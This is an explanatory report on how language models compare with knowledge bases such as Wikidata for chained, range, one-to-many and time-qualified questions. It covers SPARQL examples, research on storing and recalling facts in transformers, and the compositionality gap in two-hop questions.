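# What a language model cannot look up in its own weights: chained, numerical-range, one-to-many and time-qualified questions

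## Facts as triples, and the questions a knowledge base can answer

A knowledge base is a store of explicit facts that software can search with formal queries. Two large public examples are Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and YAGO, which researchers built largely from Wikipedia. Search engines and virtual assistants rely on knowledge bases for direct answers. The basic unit is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Merkel, born in, Hamburg).

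A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Nobody enters facts into it one at a time, but a well-trained model will usually complete "Angela Merkel was born in" with "Hamburg". Researchers call the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone parametric knowledge. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Since 2019 researchers have asked how far such a model can serve as a knowledge base.

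Completing one fact at a time is the easy part of a knowledge base's work. People also ask it questions that chain several facts, select items by a numerical range, require every matching item, or have answers that hold only for a given time or place. In 2020, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui stored millions of Wikidata facts in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They noted that they had not tested these four kinds of questions.

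### A knowledge base of nine facts

Three recent German chancellors are enough to show all four.

| Subject | Relation | Object | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder | held office | Chancellor of Germany | start 27 October 1998, end 22 November 2005 |
| Merkel | held office | Chancellor of Germany | start 22 November 2005, end 8 December 2021 |
| Scholz | held office | Chancellor of Germany | start 8 December 2021, end 6 May 2025 |
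| Schröder | born in | Mossenberg | |
| Merkel | born in | Hamburg | |
| Scholz | born in | Osnabrück | |
| Mossenberg | population | 254 | on 31 December 2015 |
| Hamburg | population | 1,869,473 | on 31 December 2025 |
| Osnabrück | population | 166,257 | on 31 December 2025 |

The last column holds qualifiers, extra data attached to a triple that limits it. According to the tutorial *Statements with Qualifiers* (2020), many Wikidata statements have them because a plain triple leaves too much out. Without the dates in the first three rows, the table would list three people as chancellor but not show when each served. Population figures also need dates. The Hamburg figure comes from Statistikamt Nord's *Bevölkerung in Hamburg 2025* (2026), and the city had 6,908 fewer people a year earlier. A qualifier can also be a place, and YAGO2, a later version of YAGO, builds both time and place into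 its facts.

Entering even nine facts requires some decisions. *Schröder, Gerhard*, a regional library record in the Niedersächsische Bibliographie, lists Schröder's birthplace as Mossenberg, a village that now belongs to the town of Blomberg. The population figure of 254 covers Mossenberg and neighbouring Wöhren. A curator who entered Blomberg instead would have to record a population of 15,367. Either choice is defensible, but the choice could change the result of a query about small birthplaces.

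### Four queries

SPARQL is the standard query language for stores of triples. A user writes triples with some positions left open, marking each with a question mark and a name. The software then finds every way to fill those positions so that all the triples match records in the store. The queries below use readable names. Wikidata uses codes, such as P19 for place of birth, which make real queries harder to read but work the same way.

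What is the population of Merkel's birthplace? No record connects Merkel to a number of inhabitants, so the answer takes two lookups:

```
SELECT ?n WHERE {
  :Merkel :bornIn ?place .
  ?place :population ?n .
}
```

The first line matches one record and sets `?place` to Hamburg. The second line matches the population record for that same place, which gives 1,869,473. Combining records that share a value is called a join. Each lookup is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Hamburg, which the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity, the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. A join works as well for an obscure bridge entity as for a famous one, and it doesn't require that anyone has written a sentence mentioning both Merkel and the population of Hamburg. The University of Edinburgh's *SPARQL Query Basics* has a query of the same shape, which goes from women writers to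 their birthplaces and then to map coordinates.

Now suppose someone wants the chancellors who come from a place with more than 100,000 people:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person :heldOffice :Chancellor .
  ?person :bornIn ?place .
  ?place :population ?n .
  FILTER (?n > 100000)
}
```

This is a range query, a request for all items whose numerical value lies within given limits (here, only a lower limit). The joins produce three rows, pairing Schröder with 254, Merkel with 1,869,473 and Scholz with 166,257. The filter then compares each number with 100,000 and drops Schröder. In a large store, the software can avoid testing every row by keeping an index, a sorted list of the values, and starting at the lower limit. This works only if the store treats the values as numbers. If it compared them as text, 254 would pass the test, because "2" sorts after "1".

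The third query is the shortest. It returns everyone who has held the office:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person :heldOffice :Chancellor .
}
```

The result is an unordered set of three names: Schröder, Merkel and Scholz. A relation that links one subject to several correct objects is called one-to-many. The usual example is a country and its cities, and another is an office and its holders. The software stops when it has no more matching records, so the person asking doesn't need to know how many names to expect.

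Last, who was chancellor on 1 January 2010? A time-qualified question like this one needs the dates, and the dates belong to the term of office, not to the person. Stores such as Wikidata therefore give the statement a node of its own, to which the qualifiers attach. The query steps from the person to the term and from the term to its dates:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person :term ?t .
  ?t :office :Chancellor ; :start ?s ; :end ?e .
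  FILTER (?s <= "2010-01-01"^^xsd:date &&
          "2010-01-01"^^xsd:date < ?e)
}
```

Only Merkel's term contains that day. This query reverses the range query, since the store now holds the limits and the user supplies the point to test against them. It uses `<=` for one limit and `<` for the other because Schröder's term ended and Merkel's began on the same day, 22 November 2005. With `<=` on both sides, a query for that day would return two chancellors.

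### Counting, reversing, updating, and finding nothing

With small changes, the same kind of query can do several other things, such as counting. Replacing `?person` in the third query with `(COUNT(?person) AS ?total)` gives the answer 3. In *TP wikidata*, an exercise sheet from the École normale supérieure in Paris, students first list the presidents of the French Fifth Republic with their start dates and then count them, which takes hardly any more work.

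A user can also query a triple in either direction. From the record (Merkel, born in, Hamburg), a knowledge base can answer both "where was Merkel born?" and "who was born in Hamburg?", because the user only changes which end of the triple is left open.

Updates stay local. Friedrich Merz succeeded Scholz on 6 May 2025 and was still in office in July 2026, when he reshuffled his top posts, according to ABC News' *German leader Merz reshuffles top posts as he tries to counter* (2026). To bring the example up to date, a curator adds one record with one start date. The third query then returns four names, and no other fact in the store has moved. (The fourth query does need a repair. It demands an end date, which a sitting chancellor lacks, so its author has to make that part of the pattern optional and let a missing end date count as "still in office".)

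By contrast, changing a single weight in a language model may disturb many other facts it has memorised, as AlKhamissi, Li and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review on Language Models as Knowledge Bases*. They compare models with knowledge bases on five points: access, editing, consistency, reasoning and explanation. A user of a knowledge base maps "Albert Einstein was born in" and "the hometown of Albert Einstein is" onto one triple and so always gets the same city, whereas a model may give a different answer to each wording. A knowledge base's answers are also simple to explain, because anyone who doubts the answer to the first query can look at the two records behind it and, in a well-kept store, at the sources the curators cited.

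Finally, a query can return no rows. In the example, this happens with a query for chancellors born in a place of more than two million people. Wikidata's editors can also record that a fact does not exist. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the mathematician Alan Turing, who never married. His Wikidata entry lists "no value" for "spouse", which states that he had no spouse, while a blank would leave that unknown.

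### Where explicit stores fall short

An empty result can also mean that the store is incomplete, however. Changing the date in the fourth query to 1 January 1990 again returns no rows, because nobody had entered Helmut Kohl, who was chancellor of West Germany that day. People who work with large knowledge bases therefore usually adopt the open-world assumption, under which a missing record shows only that the store lacks the fact, not whether the fact is true. The opposite, the closed-world assumption, suits a train timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. Wikidata generally follows the open-world assumption, but a "no value" statement makes an exception for one property of one subject by recording that no value exists.

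The same caution applies to lists, which are guaranteed to be complete only relative to the store's own records. The third query returns every chancellor in the example, but the example doesn't include all ten people who have held the office since 1949.

Real knowledge bases have many such gaps. In 2021, Razniewski and colleagues found that Wikidata listed the computer scientist Yann LeCun's French citizenship but not his American one. Historians who use Wikidata should expect gaps, ambiguities and inconsistencies, especially in subjects they know well, according to Programming Historian's *wikidata for historical research*. Gaps affect chained queries more, because a join returns a result only when every link is present. For this reason, the University of Edinburgh query puts the birthplace lines under the keyword `OPTIONAL`. Without it, the results would omit any writer whose birthplace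 nobody has entered.

A third weakness is the schema, the fixed list of relations that a store's designers allow. Nobody can enter or query a fact until someone has defined a relation for it. A large knowledge base may have hundreds or a few thousand relations, but Razniewski and colleagues point out that the major ones had none linking a person to the colleagues they worked with, or a song to the person or event it is about. Ordinary text contains many such facts, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly completed "Turing worked with" and similar phrases with the names of three of his colleagues. But the fixed schema also makes the four queries possible. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that it makes multi-hop operations practical and keeps the answers consistent. A join works because "born in" always means the same thing and always points to a place.

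### What a language model returns instead

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, gave the comparison between models and knowledge bases its present form in 2019. The appeal was that a model needs no schema and no human annotation. The researchers counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". Their test, the LAMA probe, used hand-written templates to turn triples into such sentences. The main part covered 41 Wikidata relations with at most 1,000 facts each, and every answer had to be a single word from a list of about 21,000. BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, ranked the right object first for 32.3% of these facts. A knowledge base that the researchers built with relation-extraction software, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. BERT-large's score varied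 widely by type of relation. It was 74.5% on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as a capital and its country, though only two relations were of that type. It was 34.2% where many subjects share an object, and 24.3% where a subject can have many objects and an object many subjects. The last figure overstates how well the model could produce a full list of objects, because the scoring removed all the other correct objects from the ranking before checking for the one in question.

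Each sentence built from a triple tested one hop, in one direction. Some asked for a person's date of birth, but none set a numerical limit or asked what was true at a given time. The probe also made plain what kind of thing comes out of a model. A language model that reads from left to right assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each one given the tokens before it:

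$$p(w) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \ldots, w_1)$$

At each position the network condenses the text so far into a vector $h_t$, a list of numbers. A matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, both learned in training, turn this into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \ldots, w_1) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

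To answer a question, the model computes this distribution with the question as the preceding text. The software around it picks a token (often the most likely one), adds it to the text and repeats the process. BERT fills a blank using the words on both sides, but it also outputs a distribution over tokens.

The exponential in that formula is always greater than zero, so every token in the vocabulary gets some probability, whether it is true or false, and the model has no equivalent of a lookup's empty result. The top candidates can also have nearly equal probabilities. Given the blank in "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large gave Rome and Florence about 17% each and Naples about 15%, with Milan and Bologna not far behind. A reader could infer from these numbers that the composer was probably Italian, but not that he was born in Florence, the correct answer.

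Razniewski and colleagues collected similar cases from GPT-3. For LeCun's citizenship, the model gave France 67% and Canada 26%, while the United States, which is correct, got a very low score. For "Alan Turing married", it gave "Sara Lavington" 21%. The prompt "the first woman on the moon was" produced Sally Ride and other astronauts, none of whom landed there. When asked who had won the Turing Award, computer science's main prize, the model mixed real winners with a wrong name. Wikidata listed all 73 winners at the time. A user could find more winners further down the model's ranking, but right and wrong names are mixed together, and there is no rule for where to stop.

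GPT-3 is old, and current chat models can write out a list or reply that nobody fits the description. They still produce that list or that reply one token at a time from the same kind of distribution. No separate step searches the records and reports that it has reached the end, so a list can look finished when it isn't. GPTKB's *Chancellor of Germany* gives a neat illustration. GPTKB is a knowledge base that researchers filled by prompting a GPT model for its facts, and its entry for the office names Adenauer, Brandt, Kohl, Schröder, Merkel and Scholz. Erhard, Kiesinger, Schmidt and Merz are missing. Merz may simply have come too late for the model's training text, but the other three left office decades ago. (The relation has the prudent name "officeHoldersInclude".)

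Knowing single facts also doesn't guarantee that a model will get groups of related facts right. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reports nine tests built from groups of connected triples, including two-hop paths and pairs of inverse relations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, averaged 23.7%, compared with precision of up to 50% on the existing LAMA tests of separate facts. On inverse pairs it scored 15.3%, below the much smaller BERT at 18.1%. However, the nine tests include social bias and ambiguous names, which have little to do with chaining or reversal. The prompts also asked GPT-4 to replace a mask with the most probable words. BERT was trained to do this, but it is an unusual task for a chat model. The results support the ranking of the models less well than they support the conclusion that a score on isolated triples is weak evidence about questions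 that combine them.

Anyone who tests a model on such combined questions must decide how it may answer. In a closed-book test, the model gets no documents, search or tools, so every fact must come from its weights. This restriction matters more now that many assistants search the web, because an answer copied from a search result reveals little about what the weights contain. A closed-book test can still allow chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. Without it, the model must rely on latent reasoning, reaching the answer inside the network with no written steps.

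The difference between chain of thought and latent reasoning is large for a question like "What is the population of Merkel's birthplace?" With chain of thought, the model can first write that Merkel was born in Hamburg. Since "Hamburg" is then in the text, the second hop only requires completing a single fact. With latent reasoning, the model has to identify Hamburg without writing it, then use it to find the population before the last layer of the computation that produces the answer's first token.

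## Storing millions of Wikidata triples in a transformer

The LAMA probe used only single-word answers, so it could include "France" but not "United Kingdom" or "Sesame Street". Many of the millions of entities in Wikidata have names that are several tokens long. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) examines whether a transformer can store facts on the scale of a real knowledge base, and whether users can then retrieve them in ordinary language.

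### Ten million sentences

Nobody can say exactly how many facts a Wikipedia article contains, so the researchers made their training text from triples. For each of the 100 most frequent Wikidata relations, they wrote one template, such as "S was born in O", and filled the slots with entities (the people, places, works and other things that Wikidata describes). This gave 5 million statements about up to 1 million entities, and a larger set of 10 million statements about up to 6 million. They trained the model to fill in the hidden object of each statement until it got 99% of the statements right or stopped improving. Because the aim was storage, there was no separate test set, and the scores below are for the training statements.

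The experiment compared three ways for a model to name an object:

| Representation | How the model names an object | Entities | Statements | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | picks from a vocabulary with one entry per entity | 1 million | 5 million | 97% |
| Surface form | writes out the name, token by token | 6 million | 10 million | 90% |
| Continuous | outputs a vector, which software matches to the nearest entity | 6 million | 10 million | 67% |

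In each case the best model was a transformer with the dimensions of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT, but it started from random weights. Starting from RoBERTa's pretrained weights made it worse at storing facts.

Symbolic entities gave the highest accuracy, but computing a softmax over 6 million entries was impractically slow. With surface names, the model failed on most names that were both long (12 or more pieces) and rare (ten statements or fewer). Continuous vectors avoided the problem with long names but not the one with rare entities. The entities in most of the wrongly remembered statements had a median frequency of 3, while most of the correct statements involved entities that occurred more than 100 times. Vectors stored the most facts per parameter, so Heinzerling and Inui used them to measure how capacity grows. Requiring 80% accuracy, they found that a model with 55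 million parameters could hold 1 million facts and one with 160 million could hold 7 million, with capacity growing roughly linearly in between. They concluded that models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters might hold much or even all of Wikidata.

### One object per question

To give every query a single right answer, Heinzerling and Inui kept one arbitrarily chosen object wherever a subject had several, and discarded the rest. This choice matters more for this report's subject than any of the scores. Germany borders nine countries, but the model would have learned only one of them from the template "S shares a border with O". If that one was Poland, the answer "Austria" would have counted as an error. The 97% and 90% scores were therefore measured on a simplified Wikidata in which every country has one neighbour and every film has one cast member.

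The templates simplified the data in other ways too. "S held the position of O" has no room for a start or end date. Both slots take entities, so no statement gave a population or a date of birth. (The entity vectors did encode some numerical attributes, but no query asked for one.)

The researchers' closing remarks list four kinds of query they did not try: multi-hop questions, one-to-many relations, numerical ranges, and facts qualified by time and location. Without new data, they could have tested the same models only on the multi-hop questions, because their data preparation had removed the information needed to answer the other three kinds correctly.

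### The same fact in other words

Heinzerling and Inui concede that a database can store the same triples in less space and with perfect accuracy, but they hoped a language model would let people word their queries more freely. To test this, they trained the pretrained RoBERTa-base on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 control statements of the form "S died in O". Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton, so a model that had merely linked Einstein with one city would get one of the two wrong. After the model had learned 98% of the statements, they changed the wording.

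Adding an ellipsis lowered accuracy to 95%, and adding an exclamation mark lowered it by 8 points. The model recalled 35% of the birthplaces with "S, who is from O", 32% with a question, and 20% with "S is from O". With other wordings, such as those that put the birthplace in brackets or mentioned a death as a distraction, it recalled between 3% and 13%. Being from a place isn't quite the same as being born there, which may explain part of the loss for the "from" wordings, but not the loss from adding an exclamation mark. In general, the further the model's internal representation of a new wording was from that of the original, the fewer facts the model recalled (a correlation of −0.68).

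A little extra training repaired much of this. The model handled the closer paraphrases well after 5 to 50 examples in the new wording, but needed up to 500 to reach 90% accuracy on the most distant ones. Those 500 examples can't have taught it the other 99,500 birthplaces, so these must already have been in the weights, even though the model couldn't retrieve them when asked in the new wording. Pretraining helped here, although it had hurt storage. Without it, accuracy on the most distant wordings stayed between 1% and 4% even after 500 examples.

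A larger experiment of the same kind had similar results. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Large-Scale Knowledge Base*, trained two sizes each of T5 and LLaMA-2, language models from Google and Meta, on 46 million Wikidata triples with 2,157 relations. The best model, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 81.64% on a sample of the stored triples, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The 7-billion-parameter version was only slightly worse, and every model did better on common facts than on rare ones. After fine-tuning on about 11,400 ordinary questions, the models answered new questions better than versions not trained on the triples. However, storing the triples did little to help them infer inverse facts, and their gains in combining two facts levelled off while memorization was still improving.

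### How a transformer recalls one fact

These experiments treat the model as a box that either returns the right object or doesn't. Other researchers have looked inside. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In layer $\ell$, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ receives two additions:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

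The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which copies information from earlier positions in the text. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a feed-forward network, also called an MLP, which works on each position separately:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\!\left(W_I^{\ell}\left(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1}\right)\right)$$

Researchers often read this formula as a key-value memory. Each row of $W_I$ is a key, a pattern to compare with the incoming vector. The function $\sigma$ suppresses weak matches. Each key that matches well adds its value, the corresponding column of $W_F$, to the output. On this reading, a key that matches Merkel's name might have a value that makes "Germany" or "chancellor" more probable.

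Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which it completed correctly. The process they found has three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token ("Music") with many attributes of the subject, whether or not the prompt asks about them.
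2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model will make its prediction.
3. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to pull the matching attribute ("Apple") out of the subject's vector and into the last position.

The evidence for enrichment comes from the logit lens, a method that converts the vectors in a model's intermediate layers into word predictions. For the "Iron Man" vector, it gives "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark", among others. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. The token vectors that enter the first layer scored much lower, so the layers must have added most of these associations. Switching off the early feed-forward updates showed that they were the main source.

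To trace how information moves, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time. When they cut the last position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers, so in this account information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. Extraction by attention appeared in only about 70% of predictions, even though the models answered these prompts correctly.

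### How well the account has held up

The broad sequence has held up better than the claim that feed-forward layers store the facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of analysis on 17 models. They added noise to the subject to spoil the answer, then restored one component at a time to see which brought the answer back. In GPT and LLaMA models it was mostly the early feed-forward layers, as expected. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. The detailed results come from small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and from 100 facts per model. One test, which cut off each component in turn, at first failed to confirm the role of attention, but they confirmed it when they blocked the components' outputs directly.

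There is also an alternative to the key-value reading. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in the subject's vector, as a sum of the vectors for all its attributes. The feed-forward network then only has to select the attribute that the relation calls for. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vectors need a length proportional to $R \log N$, and small models trained on random facts needed about that length in practice. The researchers also froze a trained feed-forward network and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded new facts. The network retrieved these facts without retraining, which it couldn't have done if it were a lookup table of the old ones. This is mainly a result about toy models, but the researchers suggest that such vectors might form in the middle layers of large models,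 which would fit the enriched subject vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J.

A bigger problem for the comparison with knowledge bases is that a model may not keep a single record of each fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. They asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all the formats drew on one shared record, a fact that became available in one format should have become available in every other format the model could already handle, but this didn't happen in 47.9% of the cases they could test.

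They then searched other models for small sets of components that supported one fact in one format. In one typical experiment, removing such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. A model may have several partial copies of a fact that a knowledge base records once, and a question reaches only some of those copies.

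### How many facts fit

The simplest explanation for a model's failure to answer is that it lacks the capacity to store the fact. Counting triples measures capacity only crudely, because some facts contain more information than others, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted bits instead. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. A birth city chosen uniformly at random from 200 contains $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. The same calculation gives about 47 bits for all of a person's attributes (the place of work adds nothing, since it follows from the employer). The researchers wrote the facts out as short biographies, trained models of many sizes on them from scratch, and calculated the least information each model must contain to predict as well as it did.

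The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, one of these invented people takes up roughly two dozen parameters. With 100 presentations, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Models came close to 2 bits per parameter even without any feed-forward layers, another sign that a network can store facts elsewhere.

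Ordinary training text is less favourable for storing facts. When seven-eighths of the text was useless for learning the facts, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the drop to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random data, which left nothing to generalize from. The relation between model size and stored facts is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall.

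Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, also found that capacity grows linearly with model size. They calculated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion triples. Extending Heinzerling and Inui's line to the same number of triples gives about 260 billion parameters, but at 80% accuracy instead of 95% and with ready-made vectors for the entities. Both figures are long extrapolations from models of at most half a billion parameters. Lu and colleagues also found that related facts save little space. A fact and its reverse took up about as much room as two unrelated facts. Models also saved little space when they stored two companies' longitudes and the difference between them, whereas a knowledge base would compute the difference on request.

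Capacity limits how many rare facts a model can store, but it's a poor explanation for a large model's failures on facts that appeared many times in its training data.

### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) devised a test of whether a model lacks a fact or merely fails to produce it. The test needs no access to the weights. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what comes next. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time in either version. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction ("where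 did Oasis first play?" and "who first played at the Boardwalk?"), and the model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

The study covered more than 4 million graded responses from 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models tested, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

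The difference between encoding and recall is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of capacity. Reversed questions were also harder to answer than direct ones, the known "reversal curse", but not when the model could choose from a list.

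The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded after one success, but a single failure in four stops it from counting as known. A long passage may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to filter out guessable facts. The facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers make sure to include in training, so 95% is probably too high for knowledge in general. But the thresholds have little effect on the direct comparison of rare and popular facts, because they were the same for both groups.

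Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural rephrasings, which seems to contradict the 2020 experiment. The results probably differ because RoBERTa learned each birthplace from one template, while a large model's training text states a well-known fact in many different sentences. The rephrasings that Calderon and colleagues used were also all questions, whereas the copies that Elhelo and colleagues found belonged to different tasks, such as completing a sentence or judging a statement. A current model can probably handle a change of wording and still fail when the task changes.

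Other methods also suggest that models hold facts they don't produce. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers read the right answer from a model's internal state while its output was wrong, and others in which a model scored the right answer above the alternatives but never generated it in many attempts. Strict marking also makes models appear to know less than they do. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, restricted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the exact entity names in a knowledge base, and its score on 19,137 questions rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. Some of that gain must come from the restriction itself, which ruled out many wrong answers by permitting only names that were possible objects of the relation in question.

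According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning can make a model recall some of these facts reliably by rewarding its own rare correct answers. This adds no new facts and works only if the model already gives the right answer occasionally.

### Why reasoning helps with simple questions

Chain of thought lets a model write down the bridge entity in a two-hop question. It can also help with a question that needs only one lookup, though the reason is less obvious. In Calderon and colleagues' test, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't encoded.

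Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps, using three models whose reasoning could be switched on and off. They tested the models on two sets of 1,000 closed-book questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, almost all of them single-hop. For each question they drew up to 100 answers and checked whether any was right. Both modes had the same number of attempts, so neither had more chances of a lucky guess, and the models did better with reasoning on throughout. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, so breaking problems into steps can't be the main explanation.

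Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

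The rest comes from what the model writes while reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini answered incorrectly. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from such reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. Gemini again named the right king. Across the questions, these lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, while filler of the same length did much worse. Elhelo and colleagues' experiments suggest another reason that reasoning helps. When they removed the components that supported a fact in one format, reasoning largely restored the answer, apparently by drawing on the components for other formats.

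However, the facts a model recalls can be wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of that gap, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

When a model gives the wrong population for Merkel's birthplace, it may never have stored the population of Hamburg, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. But if it correctly answers "Where was Merkel born?" and "What is the population of Hamburg?" when asked separately, then it has stored both facts and can recall them, but failed to combine them.

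## Chaining facts that a model learned in pretraining

In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues named this kind of failure the compositionality gap, which is the share of chained questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer each of the single questions inside them. The gap is still wide in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models missed only one single-hop question between them, but each answered only 11 to 14 of the 20 chained questions correctly, depending on the model and the wording. They often stopped one hop short, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A join can't go wrong this way, because the query specifies which variable to return.

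### "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is"

To complete this prompt by chaining, a model has to link the song to John Lennon and Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six LLaMA and Pythia models, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, handle such prompts. They built 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata. For each model, they compared prompts it completed correctly with prompts it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately.

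The most important positions in the prompt are the last token of the song's title, where the first hop ends, and the final "is", where the model makes its prediction. The researchers read the vectors at these positions with Patchscopes, which, unlike the logit lens, copies a vector into a second prompt. That prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder that the vector replaces. The model then continues the pattern, and if it describes John Lennon, the vector encoded him.

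In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity became readable at the end of the first hop around layer 8, on average. The final answer became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 17. In between, mostly in the middle layers, attention carried information from the end of the first hop to the end of the prompt.

The second lookup in a chained question is at a disadvantage because it starts later in the network. In a direct question such as "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name enters at the first layer, and the early feed-forward layers can add facts about him. The chained question refers to Lennon without naming him, so a vector that represents him forms only several layers later. By then, the computation may have passed some of the layers that would have supplied his spouse. An ordinary transformer runs through its layers once per token, so it cannot go back to those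 layers.

The timing of the failures supports this explanation, at least in some models. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable around layer 9, information moved to the last position around layer 10, and the answer became readable around layer 13 or 14. When it failed, the bridge entity became readable around layer 12, but the information had already moved around layer 7, apparently before the first hop was finished. In LLaMA 2 13B, however, the bridge entity appeared equally early in successes and failures.

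Biran and colleagues then tested the explanation by taking a vector from a later layer, inserting it at the same position in an earlier layer, and running the model from there. This "back-patching" lets the earlier layers work on a vector that already encodes Lennon. It repaired between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. However, a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs. Nobody knows in advance which pair to use. The result is good evidence that the weights often held what the model needed, but it gives little indication of how often a practical fix would succeed.

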